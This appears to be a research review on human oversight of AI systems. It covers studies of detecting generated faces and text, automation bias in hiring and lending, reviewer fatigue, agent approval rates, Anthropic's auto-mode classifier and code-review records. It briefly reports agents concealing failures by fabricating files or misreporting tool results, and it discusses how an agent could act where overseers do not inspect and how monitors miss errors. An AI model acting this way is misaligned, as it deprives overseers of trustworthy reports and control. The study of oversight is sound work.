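Later generators made the task harder. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used 80 photographs and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, a newer GAN. They tested ordinary viewers recruited online and "super-recognizers", people with exceptional scores on face recognition tests. Some participants first took a five-minute course that pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on practice faces.

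The share of generated faces that people catch isn't enough to judge them by, since someone who calls every face generated catches all of them. Gray and colleagues therefore also calculated sensitivity:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

H is the share of generated faces that a person calls generated, F is the share of real faces that the person calls generated, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone who calls 69% of generated faces and 31% of real ones generated has a d′ of about 1. A negative d′ means real faces look more artificial to the person than generated ones.

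| | Ordinary viewers, untrained → trained | Super-recognizers, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces caught | 31% → 51% | 41% → 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.49 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.74 |
| Picked the generated face out of a pair | 42% → 48% | 54% → 64% |
| Average response time, single faces | 1.6 s → 3.0 s | 2.2 s → 4.3 s |

The averages imply that ordinary viewers wrongly flagged about half of the real faces with or without the course, so their 20-point rise only took them from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. The super-recognizers did improve, because they caught many more generated faces while still flagging a little over a third of the real ones.

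Rehman and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with faces from both a GAN and a diffusion model. Their 184 participants judged 16 faces, then either took a training session or had a coffee break, then judged 16 more. The trained group did moderately better overall because it caught more generated faces, but it also rejected more real ones than the break group.

Courses of this kind teach people to find flaws that the next generator may not have. Gray and colleagues report that their participants did worse than those in earlier studies, and attribute this to the move from StyleGAN2 to StyleGAN3. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that people cannot reliably identify generated pictures, even of faces they know.

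Half of the faces in these tests were generated, which makes the results look more useful than they would be in practice. If a moderator as accurate as a trained super-recognizer checked 1,000 profile pictures, ten of them generated, the moderator would catch about six and also flag around 350 real people. Fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. A real moderator can also search for other copies of the picture or read the account's messages, whereas the experiments tested only whether people could judge a picture from the face, with a limit of 10 or 15 seconds per face.

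Text is not much easier to judge. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the capacity of human reviewers, summarises experiments in which people told generated text from human writing with modest accuracy and relied on flawed rules of thumb. In others, labelling a text as AI-generated made readers rate it as less accurate, whether or not it was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. Like the course for ordinary viewers, the label made people more suspicious but no better at spotting what was wrong.

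### Following wrong advice

Most overseers already know that a machine produced what they are checking, and need to judge whether it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this harder. So does the related problem of anchoring, in which people who see the system's answer before forming their own start from that answer and are more likely to agree with it.

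To see whether advice does more good than harm, a researcher needs to know how often people make mistakes without advice (a), with correct advice (c) and with wrong advice (b). If a share e of the advice is wrong, advice reduces mistakes overall when

$$(1-e)\,c+e\,b<a$$

Suppose people make mistakes in 20% of cases when working alone, 8% when given correct advice and 50% when given wrong advice, and that 5% of a system's advice is wrong. With the advice, they make mistakes in 10.1% of cases overall, about half as many as without it. But when the system is wrong, they make mistakes two and a half times as often as they would have alone. They also make about twice as many mistakes as the system would by itself, because they catch half of its mistakes but reject 8% of its correct advice, which makes up most of what it gives. Readers can't separate these effects in a study that reports only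 overall accuracy.

The calculation needs a known right answer for each case, which hiring and lending often lack. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a system's provider and the firm using it may understand fairness differently, so it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a particular decision. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing groups. If people with a biased adviser choose fewer women than people without one, the adviser caused the difference, and researchers don't need to know the right choice in each case.

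### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involving 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the procedure in detail.

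The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which measured how well they would do as employees. They also played a lending game, in which each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

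Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. They earned money based on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to get no advice, 474 to get advice from the fair model and 477 to get advice from the generic model. The screen showed the model's overall grade for each applicant and a plus or minus for each characteristic. The researchers told participants who got the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

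The professionals mostly ignored the models' advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, as often as if they had followed the grade in one choice out of ten and tossed a coin in the others. They gave the fair model no more weight than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, though this may be partly because the researchers had trained the models on these same applicants.

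The advice still changed who was chosen. Without a model, the professionals favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian ones, and these preferences influenced choices as much with a model as without.

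Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet overseers can reject most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, if they reject it for reasons unrelated to the bias. To block the discrimination, participants would have had to discount the marks for gender and nationality and keep the rest. They had the power to do this and the information they needed, since the screen showed those marks separately and the researchers had given a warning. However, the payment scheme rewarded them only for the applicant's performance.

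Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that people have the same motive at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The weak point was what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, which a better explanation of the model's grades would not have fixed.

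A hiring experiment at the University of Washington found people more willing to go along with a biased system. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. People may rely on a suggestion more when the candidates are otherwise equal. In the European experiment, applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so participants had other grounds for choosing.

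Both experiments gave people simple recommendations, and the European one used a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) instead of a language model. A generated credit assessment might persuade a loan officer more than a row of plus and minus signs, but it might also give a careful officer more to check. Neither experiment can show which effect would be larger.

### From twelve choices to a working day

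Twelve choices are too few to bore people, and participants in tests like these usually know that their judgement is being studied. At work, a reviewer may check similar items for years, almost all of them acceptable. Naito argues that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. If so, laboratory tests in which half the items are bad would overstate how well people catch errors on the job.

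Professionals at work can consult colleagues, look up sources and take longer over a difficult case. They also learn how a system tends to behave if someone tells them how earlier decisions turned out. The professionals in the lending experiment had none of these advantages, so their results may understate what a well-organised bank could do.

Naito cites little evidence from daily work, and it is not encouraging. After promotions that reduced the hours allotted to each application, patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. About one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two large computer-science conferences, contained at least two references that a model had probably invented. Reviewers had either missed these references or not objected to them. Anyone can check a reference, so the reviewers probably lacked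 time or attention.

Naito writes the number of errors that get through in a given period as

$$V\,p\,(1-d)$$

where V is the number of items, p is the probability that an item contains an error, and d is the probability that the reviewer catches it. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 documents a week, 2% of them have errors, and the team catches 70% of those. Six errors get through. If a better model halves the error rate but triples the number of documents, and the hurried team now catches only 40%, then 18 get through. The model is twice as accurate, but three times as many errors reach the public.

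In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers adds only 2.6 years before it exceeds their capacity. The growth rates are assumptions, and Naito presents the whole capacity constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The constraint also doesn't apply where a program can check the results, or where an organisation controls how much material comes in. For example, a bank whose agents draft internal reports could have them draft fewer.

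### What changes when the system acts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent makes these problems worse and adds the approval fatigue described earlier. The agent proposes a step before the user has thought about it, so the user may anchor on the proposal. If the user looks away for a few minutes, they lose track of what the agent has done and why, and lack the context to judge its next request.

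The central idea, which Mitchell and colleagues phrase as "oversight degrades the overseer," comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about its current state. The system still hands over control when something unusual happens, which is when the operator needs the most skill.

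An accountant whose agent reconciles the books could gradually lose the ability to spot its mistakes. At first, the accountant checks the agent's entries against experience of doing the job by hand. After two years of approvals, that experience has faded, and a colleague hired in the meantime never had it. When the agent then misclassifies an unfamiliar transaction, both accountants see the entry and have the authority to reject it, but neither recognises that it is wrong.

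Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that supports parts of this story. The studies link long-term use of automated systems to reduced vigilance and weaker skills, and show that experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially slightly outside their field. One early study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with help is a different task from supervising an agent, and a change in brain activity doesn't show that anyone misses more errors. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no new measurements, and the claim that supervising agents wears people down over months is still mostly an inference from other kinds of automation.

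Developers have tried to help overseers by showing them plans, explaining the system's reasoning and making them pause before they decide. A plan lets the user object early, but experienced programmers sometimes assume the agent will follow it. Explanations can be wrong and can further anchor the user's judgment, and Naito notes that they have often failed to reduce automation bias. Requiring people to think before they see the answer has better support, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Most of this evidence concerns people who receive a single piece of advice, so it can't show how many of an agent's errors a user would catch during an hour of approvals.

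### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues explain how careless clicks could make the next agent harder to oversee. Developers often judge deployed agents by signals such as how many tasks they complete and how often users object. A tired user objects less, whatever the agent does. If developers treat approval as success, training can favour whatever makes approval easy, such as confident summaries, fewer questions and plans that people can skim. Users of the retrained agent then find it even harder to stay alert.

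The user is the verifier in this loop, so the earlier arithmetic of selection applies. Each round multiplies the ratio of wrong plans to right ones by the approval rate for wrong plans divided by the rate for right plans. If an alert user approves 95% of right plans and 50% of wrong ones, the ratio falls by about 47% per round. If a tired user approves 98% of right plans and 90% of wrong ones, it falls by only about 8%. Fatigue by itself therefore makes approvals less informative but doesn't train the model to do worse.

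As with any verifier, the danger is errors that users approve more often than right answers. For example, users may prefer a confident wrong plan to a right one full of caveats. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users do respond to style in this way, preferring and trusting models that flatter them. They also cite tests in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. They suggest that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those areas.

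Some evidence supports the separate links, but the complete loop is a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to measure how approvals change as people tire, train one agent on careful approvals and another on approvals from tired people, and see whether new users miss more of the second agent's errors. A developer can also break the loop fairly easily by not treating a click as proof of quality. For a coding agent, a better signal might be whether the code is still in use a month later.

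### Would people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. They cite evidence that training models to reason better makes them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool returned. The face experiments partly support the point about speed, since people had partly learned to spot one generator's flaws when a better generator arrived. But the super-recognizers still improved after a five-minute course, so the limits of untrained people are not always fixed.

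Some critics expect better logs and explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and propose several such tools themselves, but they object that a tool can't make up for a user's exhaustion or lack of expertise. The lending experiment supports this objection, because its participants had clear information and a warning but no incentive to act on either.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that better-aligned models will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that models trained on human preferences inherit the weaknesses of the people who supply them. They also note that developers are replacing human feedback with AI feedback and self-distillation, which leaves people less able to correct a model through training. This trend also partly weakens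 their argument, because careless human approvals do less damage in training when fewer are used, although an AI grader may have learned the same preferences from earlier human rankings.

### Measuring whether the overseer is awake

Mitchell and colleagues propose about 20 remedies, covering software, staffing and training, and recommend combining them. The table shows a selection.

| Remedy | What happens | Problem it addresses |
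|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Anchoring |
| Limits on autonomy | The agent asks only about actions that need human judgement | Fatigue from repeated approvals |
| Batch review | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Loss of context |
| Practice without AI | Staff regularly do the task themselves | Loss of skill |
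| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers change tasks or stop for a while | Fatigue |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the output | Mixed motives |

The remedies can conflict. Batch review reduces interruptions, but a user who reviews ten payments together sees them only after the agent has prepared them all, and may be reluctant to discard that work. Pre-commitment takes nearly as long as doing the task, so it makes sense for a large loan but is hardly worthwhile for renaming a file.

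An organisation also needs to know whether its reviewers are paying attention, which ordinary records don't always show. If a reviewer approves actions faster and objects less often, the reviewer may have stopped reading, or the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two cases by planting known errors in the agent's output. A reviewer who rejects fewer real actions but still catches the planted errors is probably working with a better agent. One who also misses the planted errors needs a break, a different task or more training.

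Such tests need many planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the estimated rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. If a reviewer checks 50 actions a day and one of them contains a planted error, reaching 100 planted errors takes 20 working weeks. A team can pool its results to learn sooner that something is wrong, but the pooled results don't show which member needs help.

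Frequent planted errors also change what the test measures. Reviewers who know that one action in 50 is a test have a reason to stay alert. This is useful, but their score could overstate their chance of catching a real error that occurs once in 10,000 actions. The organisation must also make sure that a planted payment never goes out, even if a reviewer approves it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use this kind of monitoring for surveillance, and that staff may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. For example, a reviewer might learn to recognise the planted errors and let other kinds through.

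## Usage records, surveys and interviews on deployed systems

Tests with planted errors measure how well reviewers perform, while usage records show what people do outside tests, such as whether a user approved an agent's command or whether a colleague reviewed a change to a program. These records cover far more people than any experiment, all doing their own work. However, the company that sells a system usually holds the records and decides which figures to publish.

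### Generated text in reviews, papers and code

In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, an AI reviewer gave the rejecting score less than half as often once a third of its training reviews were AI-generated. The share of AI-generated text in recent conference reviews may already be nearly that high. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a text detector on the papers and reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a later edition of the conference that Ho and colleagues studied. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

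Emi wrote the analysis for Pangram, which sells the detector and urges conferences to use such tools. As a control, Emi ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT's release. It misclassified about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated, so false positives on human writing can hardly explain the 21%. The control is weaker evidence that the detector can distinguish reviews a model wrote from reviews a model heavily edited. If a reviewer read the paper, noted three objections and had a model write them up, the detector might put the review in either category.

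Review scores rose with the amount of AI involvement, so Emi argues that many reviewers let models judge the papers as well as word the reviews. If reviewers had used models only to phrase their own opinions, average scores should have been the same at every level of AI involvement. The pattern isn't proof, because reviewers who are short of time might both use a model and score papers generously. But it is consistent with the leniency that Ho and colleagues found in their AI reviewer.

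ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for what it writes. According to Emi, the rules allow help with spelling and grammar, but having a model write an entire review may breach the code of ethics. The detector's results suggest that a model wrote one review in five, although officially a person judged the paper in every review.

The share of papers flagged as AI-generated varies widely even within one field. NeurIPS ran Pangram's detector on 969 papers submitted to its 2026 position paper track, and 273 of them (28.2%) scored 100%. A score of 100% means the detector found generated text in every stretch of the paper, though a model may not have written every word. An earlier check classed only 1% of accepted ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated. A developer who collects papers for training would therefore learn little from a single average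 for the field.

Public code also contains a growing amount of AI-generated material. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. It detected no AI use in early 2024 and traces of it in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study. The 17% is a minimum, because programmers can paste in generated code without leaving a trace.

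These figures describe material that a developer could collect, some of which carries the name of a human reviewer or programmer. They do not measure the share of any model's training data that is machine-generated, which also depends on what the developer collects and filters out.

### How often people approve and interrupt an agent

The most detailed public records of people supervising agents come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

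Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step (being "in the loop"), so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (being "on the loop"). However, the experienced users may have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

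An interruption also doesn't show that the user was watching closely. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), which a user can notice without reading anything the agent has written. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which left little time to watch. The longest turns matter more for oversight. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

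Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex. A Claude model classified the calls. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, the model was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds. They could also be too low, because a customer's staff may check the results later, which Anthropic cannot observe.

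In the sample, 0.8% of the tool calls (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. An average doesn't show whether people reviewed these actions more carefully than the rest.

The report argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data give some support to that view, but such a rule would also make Anthropic's own product less convenient.

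Anthropic's staff delegate more to its agents than most of its customers do. Between August and December 2025, they cut their interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, with about 30,000 agents running at once. The 26% figure is based on ratings by the company's own models. If one person could follow ten agents at a time, watching all of them would take 3,000 people. Supervision at that scale probably consists mostly of setting limits and checking results.

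### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code used to ask for permission before changing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic suspects that many users approved by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe and routine.

The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Here are two invented cases, each with 1,000 proposed actions and the same approval rate.

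| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong actions rejected | 9 | 20 |
| Right actions rejected | 21 | 10 |
| Actions approved | 970 | 970 |
| Wrong actions approved | 1 | 80 |

To tell the two apart, someone other than the reviewer has to know which actions were wrong. One way is for a second person with enough time to audit a random sample of approved actions. In a sample of 100, they would find about eight wrong actions from the poor agent and most likely none from the good one. An audit catches the agent's real errors, but only after the actions have taken effect, and only if the auditor can recognise them.

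The other way is to plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding project with the agent. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

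Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that it had allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They caught six, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

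The testers may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work, because they had nothing of their own to lose. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic also built the classifier that performed better. The test counts dangerous commands caught but not harmless ones blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. It also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as code that runs safely but calculates the wrong total.

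In August 2026 Anthropic made this classifier the default for individual and team plans, under the name "auto mode". Actions that appear safe go ahead without a request for approval. The classifier blocks actions that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks too many actions in a row, the agent returns to asking before every action. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that constant requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some users responded by turning the checks off altogether. By the time of the August article, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

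A classifier adds a check to those sessions, which previously had none, but removes one for users who read each request carefully. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, as a result, nine times as much work is done between interruptions as under the old default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

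Willison (2026), a programmer writing about these results on his blog, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, because this protects the user even when every check fails.

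Users are much more critical of plans than of single commands. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Plans come up less often, and users can judge them against what they wanted. The 39% isn't an error rate, since a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. But it shows that the tool can get users to object when it asks them about a decision that matters to them.

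### A company that doubled its output

Code reviews leave better records than approval clicks, because comments show some of what the reviewer noticed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the program) per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data and stayed anonymous, and none of its employees took part in the analysis.

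| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer and the company's total number of pull requests rose to 2.09 and 3.1 times their earlier levels, respectively. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

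In absolute numbers, people did more reviewing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with a written comment from a person rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no colleague reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

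He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month. After adjusting for size, they found that the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Reviewers thus checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code, but there was too much of it, since about 90% of all pull requests carried the label by the end.

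The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the gain in output but not the loss in review. Naito does not apply the capacity constraint to organisations that control their own volume. This company could have limited its volume to what its reviewers could handle, but its target rewarded higher volume.

It's unclear whether the thinner review did any harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and in the days after an AI-authored change they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Neither measure would detect an undiscovered security hole, or code that works now but will be hard to change in two years. Automated review may also have caught many errors people used to catch.

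The size of the productivity gain is uncertain too, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The preferred estimate of He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is that adopting AI and continuing to use it raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

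Records from public projects suggest that a few very active contributors account for much of the unreviewed AI code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from someone other than the person who submitted them, a share that barely changed after 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor so that people who submit many pull requests no longer dominated.

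The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors with some of the strongest signs of automation. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. Part of the difference from other contributors therefore comes from who these people are, for example trusted programmers whose changes colleagues rarely checked, and part appeared after they began using agents.

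*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a larger lapse in another set of open-source projects, where most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. About two thirds of them came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributors' changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, the reverse of the pattern for code that people wrote without AI. However, only reviews that leave a record count as explicit, so a change that a maintainer read carefully and merged without comment would count as unreviewed.

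### What developers say they do

Interviews can show what happens where no record exists. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents and also employed the three researchers. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and most had at least seven years of programming experience, so less expert users probably find oversight harder.

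Much of the oversight that developers described happens before the agent does any work. Some keep a file of standing instructions for it, or a list of things it must never delete. Others leave the default settings alone. Many then draft a plan with the agent and divide the task into small pieces that they can test separately. One developer sometimes writes the most important lines himself and leaves the rest to the agent. Counts of approvals and interruptions include none of this work, although it may prevent more errors than either.

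The interviewees rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Their tasks were short, so they could wait for the result. They often noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's reading of interruptions as active monitoring, because an experienced user who stops a slow agent adds to the interruption rate just as one who spots a wrong step does. But the interviews took place before the most recent agents, and people may watch more closely when a task takes hours.

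The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. One said he read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only needed to work in a demonstration. Some developers said an agent's code takes longer to understand because they didn't write it. The agent may also change other parts of the code when it corrects an error, so some reread all of it after each correction.

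Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers use to keep this manageable. Each saves time and works in many cases but tends to fail in a particular way.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Check the test results instead of the code | The tests don't cover the error |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | The error is small, or the summary is wrong |
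| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer doesn't know enough to notice the error |

The value of test results depends on who wrote the tests. If the agent misunderstood the task and wrote both the code and the tests, the code can pass while doing the wrong thing. One developer suggested that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Human oversight would then rest on the tests, and would be only as good as people's ability to anticipate what might go wrong.

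Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement justifies more confidence if the agents make different mistakes, but models that learned from much of the same text are likely to share misconceptions and so can agree on a wrong answer.

The interviews also show why review records can overstate or understate human oversight. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". A log would record a complete human review, yet by his own account he was not a good judge of code in that language. In terms of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, he had the power to stop the release but lacked epistemic access. The data from He and colleagues would miss the careful reading of the developer who checks every line of his own agent's code,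 because they include only reviews by someone other than the author.

Interviews with seventeen people, mostly from one company, can't show how common these habits are. The interviewees were also describing their own work to researchers who were asking about oversight, so they may have exaggerated how careful they are. Their admissions of skimming and not watching are therefore more credible than their accounts of reading every line.

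### When checking means doing the work again

Nearly all of these records come from programming, where people can run the result to see if it works. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Relins and Birks make a stronger claim about policing, but their argument is conceptual and doesn't provide evidence about how police officers review generated text.

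They start with older systems that return a score. The officer doesn't repeat the calculation, but adds knowledge the system lacks and decides whether the score makes sense. A language model that summarises a case file, by contrast, does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out from the file. The summary therefore saves time only if the officer doesn't really check it. They conclude that a police force can't have both the full time saving and meaningful review.

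The argument is strongest for omissions. If a model summarises a 40-page witness statement and leaves out the one sentence that contradicts the suspect's account, an officer can find the gap only by reading the statement. But if the summary gives a wrong date and cites the page, the officer can check it in a minute. People can catch some kinds of error much faster than by redoing the work, though a police force that relied on such checks would still miss the omissions. Even with a full check, using the model could save some time, since reading a statement and correcting a draft may take less time than reading it and writing the summary.

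Relins and Birks also question the common advice to reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. Summarising an incident report seems routine, but a supervisor may later use the summary to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. Whoever sets the level of review has to do so before anyone knows how the text will be used.

### Adoption in finance

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial firms reported active adoption of agents. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, software engineering accounted for nearly half and finance for no more than a few percent. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of firms and the second is a share of actions. A bank can truthfully report adoption whether it has one small pilot or agents that handle thousands of payments. Some agent use at banks may also be counted as software engineering, because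 programmers there use agents too.

The usage records also show little of what financial agents do. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's sample involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. These calls averaged 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest in the sample, but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Only the customer would know that, and whether anyone had approved the trades or capped the losses.

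Adoption rates don't measure oversight. To find out how well a firm supervises its agents, survey researchers would have to ask what share of the agents' actions a person reviews, how often reviewers reject an action, and how many known errors they catch. Most firms could probably answer the first two questions from their logs. They could answer the third only if they had run audits or planted errors.

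## Case reports of autonomous systems that went wrong

A firm that never audits its agents may not learn of an error until it has caused damage. A regulator, a journalist or the firm itself then reconstructs what happened. The reconstruction can establish facts missing from usage records, including what the system had permission to do, who could have seen the error, how long it continued, what stopped it, what it cost and who paid.

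### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

One of the most detailed reconstructions concerns trading software that followed fixed rules, not a generative model. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without human approval. On 1 August 2012 the router began to buy and sell shares that no customer had ordered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

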